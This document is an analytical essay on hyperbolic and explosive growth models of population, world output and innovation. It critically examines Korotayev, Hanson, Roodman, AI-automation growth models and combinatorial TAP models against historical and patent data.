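Korotayev believes that the curves for population and milestones describe two sides of one process. The curves have the same form, with population following N = C/(2027 − t) and the milestone rate from Panov's list following y = 1.886/(2027 − t).

Bellina and colleagues call this a mistake, because the first equation describes a level (the number of people alive) and the second describes a rate (the number of milestones per year). The rate for population is dN/dt, the number of people added per year. On a hyperbola it rises as 1/(t* − t)², much more steeply than the milestone rate. The level for milestones is their running total, which rises only logarithmically as the time left shrinks. If the two processes were the same, one would expect both their levels and their rates to match.

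Korotayev had already conceded this difference in an appendix to his 2018 article. He answered it with an argument by Alexey Fomin, which Fomin (2020) sets out in Russian in *Continuous Hyperbolic Evolution from the Biosphere to the Technosphere*. If a milestone occurs each time the population multiplies by a fixed factor α, the time left before t*, which is C/N on a hyperbola, shrinks by a factor of α from each milestone to the next. The intervals between milestones shrink by the same factor, as in Panov's sequence. If α is 2.67 and C is 200 billion, milestones at populations of 1 billion, 2.67 billion and 7.1 billion come 200, 75 and 28 years before t*, so the intervals are 125 and 47 years.

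The same assumption can be written as N = Bα^n, where n is the number of milestones so far and B is a constant. Taking logarithms and then the rate of change gives

dn/dt = (1/ln α) × (1/N)(dN/dt).

The milestone rate is therefore proportional to the percentage growth rate of the population. On a hyperbola that growth rate is N/C, so the milestone rate is also proportional to the population itself. A rate and a level can thus follow the same curve, and the objection fails mathematically. The argument still assumes that the population multiplies by a constant factor between milestones, which has to be checked against the data.

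Fomin checked this with Panov's dates and averaged estimates of population.

| Period between milestones | Population multiplied by | Period shorter than the last by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10,500 to 3500 BCE | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 3500 to 750 BCE | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 750 BCE to 500 CE | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 500 to 1500 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 1500 to 1835 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 1835 to 1950 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 1950 to 1991 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

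The averages are 2.5 and 2.7, both close to Panov's acceleration factor. But Fomin's table leaves out the factor for the first period, from 40,000 to 10,500 BCE, when by his figures the population rose ninefold, from 1.1 to 10 million. Including that factor raises the average for population to 3.4.

Even a perfect match would not show that milestones depend on population, because a population that grows roughly hyperbolically towards a date near the present will multiply by about the same factor between any events spaced evenly on a logarithmic timeline. A list of unrelated events with the same dates would give the same table. Fomin admits that the choice of milestones is highly subjective. He also puts the singular date for population at 2037 and neglects the ten-year difference from the singular date for the milestones.

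He looks for more objective evidence in geology. He proposes that the number of biological species grew along the same hyperbola before humans existed, and that kinds of technology took over when evolution could no longer produce new species fast enough. To support this, he fits a curve with a singular date of 2037 to the build-up rate of sedimentary rock. However, he took that date from population data, and his rock data end more than 42 million years ago, so a singular date a million years from now would fit almost as well.

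Population growth since about 1970 has offered a better test, because two ideas that used to give the same result now make different predictions. If milestones depend on the number of potential inventors, as in Kremer's mechanism, they should now come more than twice as often as in 1970, since there are more than twice as many people. If they follow Fomin's rule, they should come less than half as often, because the growth rate has fallen by more than half. With α at 2.67, the rule gives one milestone every 47 years at the growth rate of the late 1960s and one about every 115 years at today's rate.

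Fomin's rule also implies that the next milestone requires more than 13 billion people, which is his average factor of 2.5 times the population of 5.4 billion at the last milestone, in 1991. The United Nations does not expect the world ever to reach that number. Modis, however, counts AI as a milestone that arrived in 2023, when the population was only 1.5 times as large as in 1991. If he is right about AI, milestones no longer require the population to grow that much.

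## World economic output: one accelerating curve or a series of steps

World population stopped following a hyperbolic curve when parents began to have fewer children, but incomes kept rising. Economists who want to know whether the long acceleration could continue therefore look at world output, the value of everything people produce in a year. World output equals population times output per person, so it grows faster than either when both rise.

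### The quadratic hyperbola

Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, splits output per person into m, the minimum that keeps a population from shrinking, and a surplus S. With N people, world output is

G = mN + SN.

He argues that until the 1970s the surplus per person rose in proportion to population, because more people meant more inventors and better technology. The total surplus then rises with N². If the population doubles, twice as many people each produce twice the surplus. On a hyperbola N is proportional to 1/(t* − t), so once the surplus is much larger than subsistence output,

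G = C/(t* − t)².

Korotayev fitted this curve to the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for the years 1 to 1973. The fit gave a singular date of 2005.56, or 23 July 2005, with an R² of 0.9986. The table compares the curve with Maddison's estimates and, for 2000, with actual output, in billions of 1990 dollars.

| Year | Quadratic hyperbola | Estimated output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 105 |
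| 1500 | 68 | 250 |
| 1820 | 500 | 690 |
| 1913 | 2,000 | 2,700 |
| 1973 | 16,400 | 16,000 |
| 2000 | 561,000 | 37,000 |

The curve is about 25 times too low for the year 1. This barely lowers R², because an error of $100 billion is tiny compared with output in 1973. Most of the shortfall is subsistence output, which the simplified formula leaves out. About 225 million people living on $400 a year would have produced $90 billion. The quadratic hyperbola therefore describes mainly the two centuries before 1973.

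The output curve's date of 2005 also conflicts with the theory behind it. If surplus output rises with the square of population, both should become infinite at the same time, but the population curve does so in about 2027. Bellina and colleagues also found an exponent of 2, using output figures from 700 to 2018. They assume that output grows at a percentage rate proportional to population. In such an equation, the exponent depends on the constant of proportionality, so the equation can fit an exponent of 2 but does not predict it.

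The quadratic hyperbola gives a growth rate of 2/(t* − t), which is 6% a year in 1973, 13% in 1990 and 36% in 2000. Actual world growth slowed after 1973. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a growth rate of less than 4% a year, and showed no unusual change in July 2005, the curve's t*.

### Hanson's growth modes

A series of exponentials can also produce a rising growth rate. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes economic history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. A new mode starts as a tiny sector inside the old economy. If a sector makes up a thousandth of a nearly static economy and doubles every 15 years, it is still only about 1% of the total after 50 years, but half after 150. From then on, the whole economy grows at nearly the new sector's pace.

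Hanson used 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BCE, most of them compiled by the economist Brad De Long. His preferred model has three economic modes, and he added the growth of the largest animal brains as a possible earlier mode.

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed relative to previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million years ago | |
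| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

The model allows some transitions to be sharper than others. Farming replaced hunting quickly, which makes sense because the two competed for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farms freed workers for factories and factories supplied better tools. The transition from farming to industry was so gradual that, in the model, the industrial mode doesn't overtake the older one until 2020.

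Hanson's curve missed the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. But his model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola needs only two or three, so his model should fit better even if neither describes the true process.

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that it would speed up growth as much as an earlier one had. Dividing 6.3 years by the three factors in the table gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In his illustration, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

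The timing is less certain. If industry multiplied world output only as much as hunting or farming had, the next mode should have arrived in 1996 or 1976. Measuring each mode's own growth instead gives 2067 or 2075, and using animal brains as a guide gives 2072 or 2120, depending on the method.

Hanson's argument rests on two transitions between economic modes, which are too few to show how often such transitions happen or whether another is possible. The third factor compares an economy with the size of brains, and Hanson admits the two are not directly comparable. In a later version of the paper, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

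The current mode has also grown more slowly than the model requires. In Hanson's formula, the growth rate halfway through a transition is midway between the old and new rates. This gives about 5.5% a year in 2020, on the way to 11%, but world output has lately grown by about 3% a year. De Long's figures add up to 0.7 percentage points to annual growth for better and more varied goods, which explains only part of the gap.

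To explain why the economy did not grow faster earlier, Hanson suggests that some modes require a minimum size, population density or level of technology. He points to science as a possible source of the industrial mode. The number of scientific journals was doubling every 15 years from about 1750, when world output took about a century to double. He considers machines that replace most human labour as a possible source of the next mode. Computer hardware had already been doubling every year or two for decades, though a fast-growing sector usually slows once the rest of the economy limits it.

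### Roodman's random history

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) returned to a single curve but added chance. In a process that feeds on itself, a shock such as a plague or a war can delay everything that follows, but ordinary curve fitting treats it as a temporary departure from a fixed path. Roodman borrowed mathematics from finance, where analysts face a similar problem with share prices. He hoped that adding chance would make the infinity avoidable.

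Apart from the random shocks and a small constant, his equation is

(1/G)(dG/dt) = aG^k.

He estimated k at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46%. Korotayev's quadratic hyperbola corresponds to a k of 0.5, so the two authors nearly agree on the form of the curve.

Roodman's series starts in 10,000 BCE with $1.6 billion, or 4 million people at $400 each, and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. Maddison supplied most of the estimates of output per person. To fill the gaps before 1500, Roodman assumed that income rose with population. His series therefore shows incomes falling after the Black Death, although historians think that incomes in Europe rose because fewer workers shared the land.

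He then simulated 10,000 alternative histories. Actual output mostly stayed between their 40th and 60th percentiles, so the model reproduces the broad course of history well. In a set of 20 simulated histories, output became infinite before 3000 BCE in one and was still finite in 5000 CE in others. In simulations that started from actual output in 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that it would never become infinite was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That number assumes that the equation is correct and will remain so, and this assumption is by far the larger source of uncertainty.

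| Data | Median date |
|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 2047 |
| The same series, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| De Long's series from 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 2022 |

Raising or lowering all the estimates in proportion to their uncertainty moved the predicted date of the explosion by only three or four years. Recent figures matter much more. Adding the years from 2000 to 2019 moved the date from 2031 to 2047, so the predicted explosion was only three years closer in 2019 than it had been in 2000.

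Roodman's curve fits some periods poorly, as his own checks show. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. The model also underestimated growth up to 1870 and 1913, and it has overestimated growth in recent decades. With k at 0.55 and an explosion in 2047, the curve implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019 and almost 9% in 2026, which is about three times the actual rate.

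With data starting in 1 million BCE, the model gives a 98% chance that the economy would never take off. Either humanity was very lucky or the equation leaves out something important, and Roodman thinks it surely leaves out a good deal. He prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, partly because language had changed how ideas spread by then.

Roodman still considers acceleration easier to explain than steady growth. He describes an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. If the first three inputs double, output doubles, as if someone had built a second copy of the economy. If technology doubles as well, output quadruples, because everyone can use the same idea at once. The economy then has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36. Economists usually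 obtain steady growth by assuming that technology or population grows at a fixed rate whatever happens to output.

But he reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could collapse as well as take off, not as a forecast of infinite output in 2047. In one simulation, he let economic activity use up natural resources. Output shot up, then fell to zero when the resources ran out. People would probably change their behaviour before then, but the model does not allow for that.

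### One take-off or a long acceleration

The case for a single curve depends on growth having accelerated before the Industrial Revolution. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence that it did. He traced the population figures that Kremer used for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Before about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so estimates of ancient output are largely population estimates multiplied by a nearly constant income, and errors in the population figures carry over into the output estimates.

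Garfinkel also examined newer archaeological data, including studies that infer population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. Most of the data did not clearly show hyperbolic growth, and the best-supported series were at least weakly inconsistent with it. He concluded that a single change in growth rates around the Industrial Revolution fits at least as well. His main finding is that nobody knows premodern growth rates with much confidence, which weakens the case for hyperbolic growth but does not establish an alternative.

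In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of this. He noted that the apparent speed-up between the years 1 and 1500 could disappear if estimates of the world's population in the year 1 are wrong by a factor of 1.5. But he thought the better data since 1500 show continuous acceleration and fit three exponentials badly. A model with several separate modes also has more adjustable parameters, so it needs stronger evidence.

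Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rose in direct proportion to output (k = 1), whereas any k above zero gives a singular date. Roodman agreed, however, that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and that all of them may lie in the past.

He added that Hanson's steps can also lead to a singularity. If the next mode doubled output every two weeks and lasted eight doublings, it would end after four months. A further mode 150 times as fast would last less than a day, and if each later mode sped up by the same factor, infinitely many would fit into a finite time. This requires an endless supply of faster modes, and the two past transitions are no evidence that one exists.

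Productivity may also grow along a straight line that occasionally gets steeper. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by roughly equal amounts each year instead of equal percentages. For the distant past, the yearly increase in his model becomes larger from about 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods, and find that it matches professional forecasts.

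If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it reaches 200 after 50 years, and its growth rate falls from 2% to 1%. At a constant 2% growth rate, it would reach about 270. On this account, productivity growth can speed up at a few turning points and slow in percentage terms between them.

The two patterns imply different forecasts. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that if growth comes in separate modes, it could be slower for now than a single accelerating curve would predict, and then perhaps jump suddenly. Slow growth today is therefore evidence against the single curve, but it provides little evidence about whether a new mode will come.

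### How AI could restore the feedback

Falling birth rates broke the feedback between output and the number of inventors. Machines that do research could restore it, because an economy can turn extra output into more machines. Several growth economists therefore take explosive growth seriously even if they doubt the data on ancient output.

A standard equation for research makes the condition explicit. Li and colleagues apply it to software:

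dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ.

A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing A's rate of change by A gives a growth rate of E^λ/A^β. If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as A rises, so steady growth requires ever more researchers.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that better software increases research effort in proportion, so E = cA, where c is a constant. The growth rate becomes

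c^λ A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, each improvement speeds up the next, and the equation's solution becomes infinite at a finite date. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, doubling the quality of software raises its growth rate by 23%. With β at 1, doubling it lowers the growth rate by 13%, and progress slows even though machines do all the work.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that growth can keep accelerating only if AI improves in two ways. It must become more efficient, so that the same computers can run more automated researchers, and more capable, so that it can take over more of the research. If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, people become the bottleneck in the tasks AI cannot do. If capability improves but efficiency does not, the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and growth cannot keep accelerating.

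The wider economy adds another feedback, because higher output pays for more computers, laboratories and factories. If machines could do all the work, output would be proportional to the stock of machines K:

Y = AK and dK/dt = sY,

where s is the share of output that people invest and A now stands for the productivity of the machines. The stock of machines grows at the rate sA. With s at 0.2 and A at 0.5, that is 10% a year, and if A doubles, it becomes 20%. Growth can thus be very fast even without new ideas, and it accelerates when A improves.

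Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion from a review of economic models. Fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, because machines could build more machines. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough by itself.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two feedbacks. Growth becomes explosive if together they outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of the tasks in other sectors led to a singularity within six years, a much shorter forecast than Roodman's 2020 median. The forecast depends on how strongly research in one field helps another and on whether software research can be fully automated, and it does not use ancient output figures.

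### Slow tasks, harder ideas and physical limits

Most work combines many tasks, and the slowest ones can hold back the rest. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, two of them on software. If machines did the software work instantly, the same workers could make only 2% more. If machines took over 50 hours, output would double, and if they took over 99, it would rise a hundredfold. Labour would stop limiting output only when machines took over the last hour. Software makes up roughly 2% of the American economy, so even a very large improvement in it could have a small direct effect.

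Economists call such tasks weak links. In 1986 one failed seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, however well its other parts worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the growth economist Charles Jones as saying that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but "you and I are not 100 million times more productive". In the journal version of his essay on AI, Jones puts American growth at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years. That rate stayed almost unchanged as computers improved, though few technologies have ever improved faster.

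Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, include weak links in a model of the whole economy. They estimate that 87% of the growth in American productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. Machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers, so the economy gained mainly by moving more tasks to machines. They used ChatGPT's research tool to find out when each task was automated, a method they describe as heroic.

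In their model, automation helps produce new ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates for at least the next 50 years. If AI continues the historical pattern, however, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite in about 2060, though the explosion comes only after the last weak links are gone. These numbers are preliminary, but the model's results depend heavily on how quickly ordinary work is automated.

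Forecasts for the next ten years are lower still. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates that AI will add between less than 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) nevertheless thinks that automation could eventually speed up growth, once it has removed the vast majority of weak links. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation spreads fast enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about speed. Past growth near 2% cannot settle it, because growth would look ordinary until few slow tasks remained.

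In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of an economic singularity in several kinds of data. According to Kendiukhov's summary, his tests tended to show that a singularity was not near. They can detect an acceleration already under way but cannot rule out one that starts after machines take over research. They also predate the AI systems that the newer models are based on.

Another obstacle is that ideas are getting harder to find. Chip makers, for example, have to spend more and more to keep improving their products. Roodman replies that the world can also afford far more research than before, so growth can accelerate even as each discovery becomes more expensive. His long-run data show no clear trend in how hard ideas are to find, though the data are too rough to measure this well.

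The evidence for additive growth is less favourable to an explosion. In the research equation, equal yearly gains from a constant number of researchers correspond to a β of 1. The number of researchers has risen a great deal, which points to an even higher β. For research alone to set off an explosion, λ would then have to exceed 1, meaning that doubling the research effort would more than double the rate of discovery. Software may be easier to improve than the economy as a whole, and investment from higher output could make up some of the difference, but a forecaster cannot assume that λ is greater than β.

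Physical limits rule out the infinite output in the equations, but they allow an economy thousands of times larger than today's. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the Sun. If energy use rose in step with output, growth of 30% a year, a common threshold for explosive growth, would reach that limit in about 33 years. With Hanson's doubling time of two weeks, it would take about six months. The energy limit is not an exact limit on output, because an economy can also produce more value from each joule. Growth would slow much earlier, because factories, mines and power stations take time to build.

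## Innovation as the recombination of what already exists

Recombination models count individual inventions, whereas economic growth models usually reduce technology to a single number. They assume that people make new inventions by combining existing ones. The first aeroplane combined a glider with an internal combustion engine, and Gutenberg's press combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. Each new invention can become part of later ones, so the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of inventions.

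Ten items can form 45 pairs, 120 triples and, in total, 1,013 combinations of two or more. An eleventh item roughly doubles the total, to 2,036, because every old combination can now exist with or without it. The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls everything one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible".

### The TAP equation

Kauffman's Theory of the Adjacent Possible (TAP) turns this idea into an equation. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, write it as

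M_(t+1) = (1 − μ)M_t + α₂C(M_t, 2) + α₃C(M_t, 3) + …,

with one term for every group size up to M_t. Here M_t is the number of items at step t, and μ is the share of them that goes out of use at each step. C(M, i) is the number of different groups of i items that M items can form, so C(10, 2) is 45. The constant α_i is the share of those groups that produce a new item at each step. It is normally smaller for larger groups, because many parts are harder to fit together than a few.

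Suppose that every combination works and nothing goes out of use. Two items form one pair, which makes three items. Three items form three pairs and one triple, which makes seven. Seven items form 120 combinations, which makes 127, and the next step gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. This method counts old combinations again at every step, but removing the repeats hardly slows the growth. The sequence is then 2, 3, 6, 59 and about 6 × 10¹⁷.

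The long flat stretch appears when most combinations fail. If only one in a hundred works, the first step adds, on average, 0.01 items to the original two.

| Step | Number of items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 25 | 2.32 |
| 50 | 2.92 |
| 75 | 5.12 |
| 80 | 8.05 |
| 81 | 10.6 |
| 82 | 26 |
| 83 | about 700,000 |
| 84 | a number with more than 200,000 digits |

Under the same rule, the first 75 steps add about three items and the next nine add too many to count. If one combination in 10,000 works, the period of slow growth lasts about 7,800 steps.

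Losing old items rarely changes this outcome. In the example, the items die out if more than 0.5% of them disappear at each step. Below that level, the explosion still happens, and even a loss of 0.4999% only delays it from about 85 steps to 686.

Growth before the explosion can also be exponential rather than flat. Cortês and colleagues let single items change without being combined, as when a designer improves an existing product, and made successful combinations very rare. The number of items grew by 1% a step for about 200 steps, then exploded with almost no warning. They conclude that the timing of the explosion is "essentially impossible to predict in advance". If history follows an equation of this kind, even a very long record may contain little information about when a take-off will happen.

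### The Industrial Revolution as a delayed explosion

World income per person also changed little for millennia, then took off after about 1800. Scholars have credited Calvinism, British institutions after 1688 and a new respect for commerce, among other causes. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, argue that the take-off needs no special cause. In their account, people have tinkered in the same way since they first made tools from several parts, about 300,000 years ago, and this was bound to produce a take-off eventually. They consider it largely an accident that it began in Britain.

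In the model by Koppl and colleagues, people can modify one good or combine up to four. Output depends on the number of kinds of goods, the stock of capital and the size of the population. The researchers adjusted the constants until the model roughly matched world output from the year 1 to 2015. They also considered rulers who seize inventions or the profits from them. Seizure lowers the success rate of innovation and delays the take-off, but in the model it cannot prevent it.

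The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model takes its population figures from the historical record. If capital rises in step with output, output in this model is proportional to population, which grew more than fortyfold over the period. Part of the steep rise therefore comes from the input data. The date of the take-off also depends on the success rate, which the authors chose to fit the output figures. The model shows that a constant process can produce a sudden take-off, but it does not explain why this one came around 1800 rather than ten thousand years earlier or later.

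ProSocial World's *Technological Evolution and the Inevitability of the Anthropocene* (2025) draws the stronger conclusion that humanity's transformation of the planet was to some degree inevitable. *Social Physics* (2026), an overview of the use of physics to study society, gives a reason to doubt this. Innovation is "not only search", because institutions direct money and attention, and patent law changes what is worth inventing. These influences could change the success rate so much that treating it as constant explains little.

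Koppl and colleagues do not forecast a singularity. They say they have taken on the "relatively easy task of explaining the past".

### One equation for several curves

Bellina and colleagues derive the known curves for milestones, population and output from the TAP equation, changing which combinations count in each case.

| Data | What drives growth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones | Combinations of every size | The milestone rate follows 1/(t* − t) |
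| World population | Pairs only | Population follows 1/(t* − t) |
| World output | Output multiplied by population | Output follows 1/(t* − t)² |

For milestones, they assume that groups of i items succeed in proportion to α^i. Adding up all the groups gives approximately

dM/dt = ν(1 + α)^M,

where ν sets the time scale. Each new milestone thus multiplies the milestone rate, y, by 1 + α. The rate then obeys

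dy/dt = βy², with β = ln(1 + α),

which is the hyperbolic law. Its solution is y = (1/β)/(t* − t), the same form that Korotayev fitted to the lists of Modis and Panov.

Bellina and colleagues chose combinations of every size because they "know no specific mechanisms" behind the milestones. Taken literally, this would make the formation of the Milky Way and the first flowering plants ingredients of later events. The researchers obtain an α of 0.67 for Modis's list and 0.84 for Panov's, and interpret these values as the share of possible combinations that succeed. But α depends only on the constant 1/β in the hyperbola, which is nearly the same for evenly spaced lists, so the values are not evidence that anything combined.

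The population version counts pairs because reproduction takes two people. This is a weaker explanation than the feedback through technology. With its fitted constant, the model predicts an increase of about 120 million people in a year. Bellina and colleagues say this agrees with the actual increase, which they put at 75 million.

In the output version, growth is proportional to output raised to the power 1.5, which is hardly what a count of combinations would give. Counting pairs would give a power of 2, and counting triples a power of 3. Bellina and colleagues get 1.5 by replacing population with the square root of output, a relation they take from the data.

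In each case the researchers knew the curve first and chose a version of the TAP equation that reproduces it. The equation allows a separate constant for every group size, so it can produce exponential, hyperbolic or even steeper growth. A real test would fix the group sizes from other evidence and then predict a curve. The study is more useful as a warning that different processes can produce similar curves, so a shared hyperbola does not show that bacteria, populations and economies follow the same law.

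### Why the infinity depends on the step

Bellina and colleagues' main negative result is that the total becomes infinite at the singular date only when time is continuous. With steps of fixed length, the total stays finite at every date, as in Ord's argument about time lags.

The earlier hyperbola starts at 1, grows at an initial rate of 2% a year and becomes infinite in year 50. Its step-by-step version adds 0.02N² to N once a year.

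| Year | Continuous time | One step a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| 40 | 5.00 | 4.37 |
| 49 | 50.0 | 14.1 |
| 50 | infinite | 18.1 |
| 52 | no meaningful value | 36.9 |
| 55 | no meaningful value | 575 |
| 58 | no meaningful value | about 22 billion |

The two versions agree closely for the first 25 years, so early data could not be used to distinguish them. The stepwise quantity passes 18 in year 50 without any break, but it explodes only a few years later, which is just as impossible for a real population or economy. With one step every ten years, the quantity would be only 4.1 in year 50 and would not pass 1,000 until year 90. The date of the explosion therefore depends on how long each round of growth takes, which the fitted curve does not show.

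The infinity remains even when the model counts only whole items. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, studied a version in which whole items appear one at a time, at random moments. If no items are lost, their number is certain to become infinite at a finite date. In one example that started with ten items, this took 241.7 units of time on average, with a standard deviation of 12.3. The average wait for the next item shrinks so quickly that infinitely many waits add up to a finite time, unless each round has a minimum length.

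Bellina and colleagues overlook this in their own forecast of milestones. They calculate that the next two will come in 2045 and 2065. The second falls after their singular date of 2058, and they take this as proof that a singularity does not apply to the stepwise model. But each step in their calculation lasts only until the next milestone, so the steps keep shrinking, from 45 years to 30, 20 and 13. The infinite series adds up to about 133 years, so by their procedure infinitely many milestones would still arrive before about 2103, or 2083 after correcting their 20-year error in the dates.

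The extra decades also come from the calculation, which shrinks the intervals by a factor of 1.5 at each step. The intervals in Modis's list shrink by a factor of about 2.1 on average, and using that factor would bring the end of the series back to about 2035.

A singularity date calculated from a hyperbola is therefore the point at which a continuous formula fails, and nothing has to happen in that year. The formula also does not show that growth must slow down before then. Bellina and colleagues note that their models do not include resource shortages or any other outside limit, so the date cannot indicate when such a limit will take effect.

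### Patents without a singularity

Patents are the best available record of how inventions combine technologies. American patent examiners assign each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make it new. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues used these codes to study all US patents from 1790 to 2010.

They found that 77% of patents combined at least two codes. The share with only one code fell from nearly half in the 19th century to about 12%. Throughout the period, roughly 60% of new patents introduced a new combination, and the rest reused an existing one. New codes became much rarer after about 1870, but patents and combinations continued to multiply. Invention has thus come to depend mainly on combining known technologies, in line with the theory.

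Yet the number of patents has grown exponentially, with no date at which it would become infinite. Bellina and colleagues explain this by treating codes as ingredients and patents as products. In their equation, the number of patents rises exponentially with the number of codes. The number of codes grew linearly until about 1980, so the number of patents grew exponentially over time.

The equation has no singularity because patents do not become new ingredients. This identifies an important condition for explosive growth but does not explain the straight line. New codes do come from inventions, so some feedback exists, and a full model would have to show why it is so weak. Patent counts also depend on law and business strategy. More than half of the patents in the record date from after 1980.

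Inventors have had more than enough possible combinations to work with. The roughly 161,000 patent codes can form about 13 billion pairs, while the United States had granted fewer than 10 million patents by 2010. Most combinations are useless, and the economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of them weren't like "chicken ice cream". Someone also has to test them, and the economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that the ability to process ideas can limit growth even when the number of possible ideas grows explosively.

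In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) shows how such an explosion can produce ordinary exponential growth. He treats ideas as recipes and assumes that people use only the best one. If each of N ingredients can be included or left out, there are 2^N recipes. Suppose the chance that a recipe's productivity exceeds x is e^(−x), so very good recipes are extremely rare. The best of K recipes then has a productivity of about ln K.

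| Ingredients | Recipes | Productivity of the best recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 7 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 14 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 28 |

In Jones's model, doubling the number of ingredients squares the number of possible recipes but only doubles productivity. If researchers add ingredients at 2% a year, productivity also grows at 2% a year. The number of ingredients grows exponentially because the number of researchers does. The result depends on how rare good recipes are, and growth would be faster if excellent ones were more common. Still, the model shows that the number of possible inventions can grow far faster than their value to the economy.

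### The ageing of old inventions

Recombination also slows if old inventions stop being used in new ones. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) studies two forms of this ageing. It assumes that each new invention combines k earlier ones, and measures an invention's age by the number of inventions made since.

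In the first form, usefulness falls as a power γ of age, so old inventions fade slowly and never quite disappear. The number of inventions N then follows

dN/dt = cN^(k(1−γ)),

where c is a constant. A singularity occurs if k(1 − γ) is greater than 1. If each invention combines two others, γ must be below 0.5. With γ at 0.6, a singularity would require combinations of more than 2.5 inventions on average. Growth is exponential, as it is for patents, only when k(1 − γ) equals exactly 1.

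In the second form, usefulness falls exponentially with age, and no value of k produces a singularity. While few inventions exist, nearly all of them are still useful and growth looks hyperbolic. Later, old inventions lose usefulness as fast as new ones add it, so the useful supply levels off, in one example at the equivalent of 500,000 fully useful inventions. From then on, people add about the same number of inventions every year. Solé and colleagues compare the growing stock of forgotten inventions to a black hole.

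This is a serious problem for extrapolation, because a hyperbola could fit the early data very well even if growth later became linear. But Solé and colleagues did not fit their model to the patent record, and linear growth does not match the exponential growth in patents. Technologies also seem to age slowly. Jones cites a study by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas in which more than 80% of all technologies ever developed still appeared in new patents. Ageing can remove a singularity, but nobody has shown that it explains why patent growth lacks one.

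### Predicting which combinations come next

The adjacent possible need not lead to acceleration. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (2013), which Loreto also co-wrote, examines when new words, songs and web pages appear in long sequences of data. Each novelty opens the way to others, yet novelties become rarer as the sequence continues. The number of distinct items grows as a power of the sequence's length. If the exponent is 0.7, a text ten times as long contains only about five times as many different words. But this slowdown is measured per word or song rather than per year, so novelties could still come faster over time if people wrote and listened to more.

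Researchers have had some success in predicting where the next combinations will appear. Taalbi (2022), in *Long-run patterns in the discovery of the adjacent possible*, found that the network of links between Swedish products contains information about which products will come later. *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models* (2026) treats the first patent to carry two particular technology codes together as a newly realised possibility, and finds that the way people write about the two technologies changes before that patent appears. These forecasts don't require a date for a singularity. They concern particular technologies, and other researchers can check them against later patents and products.

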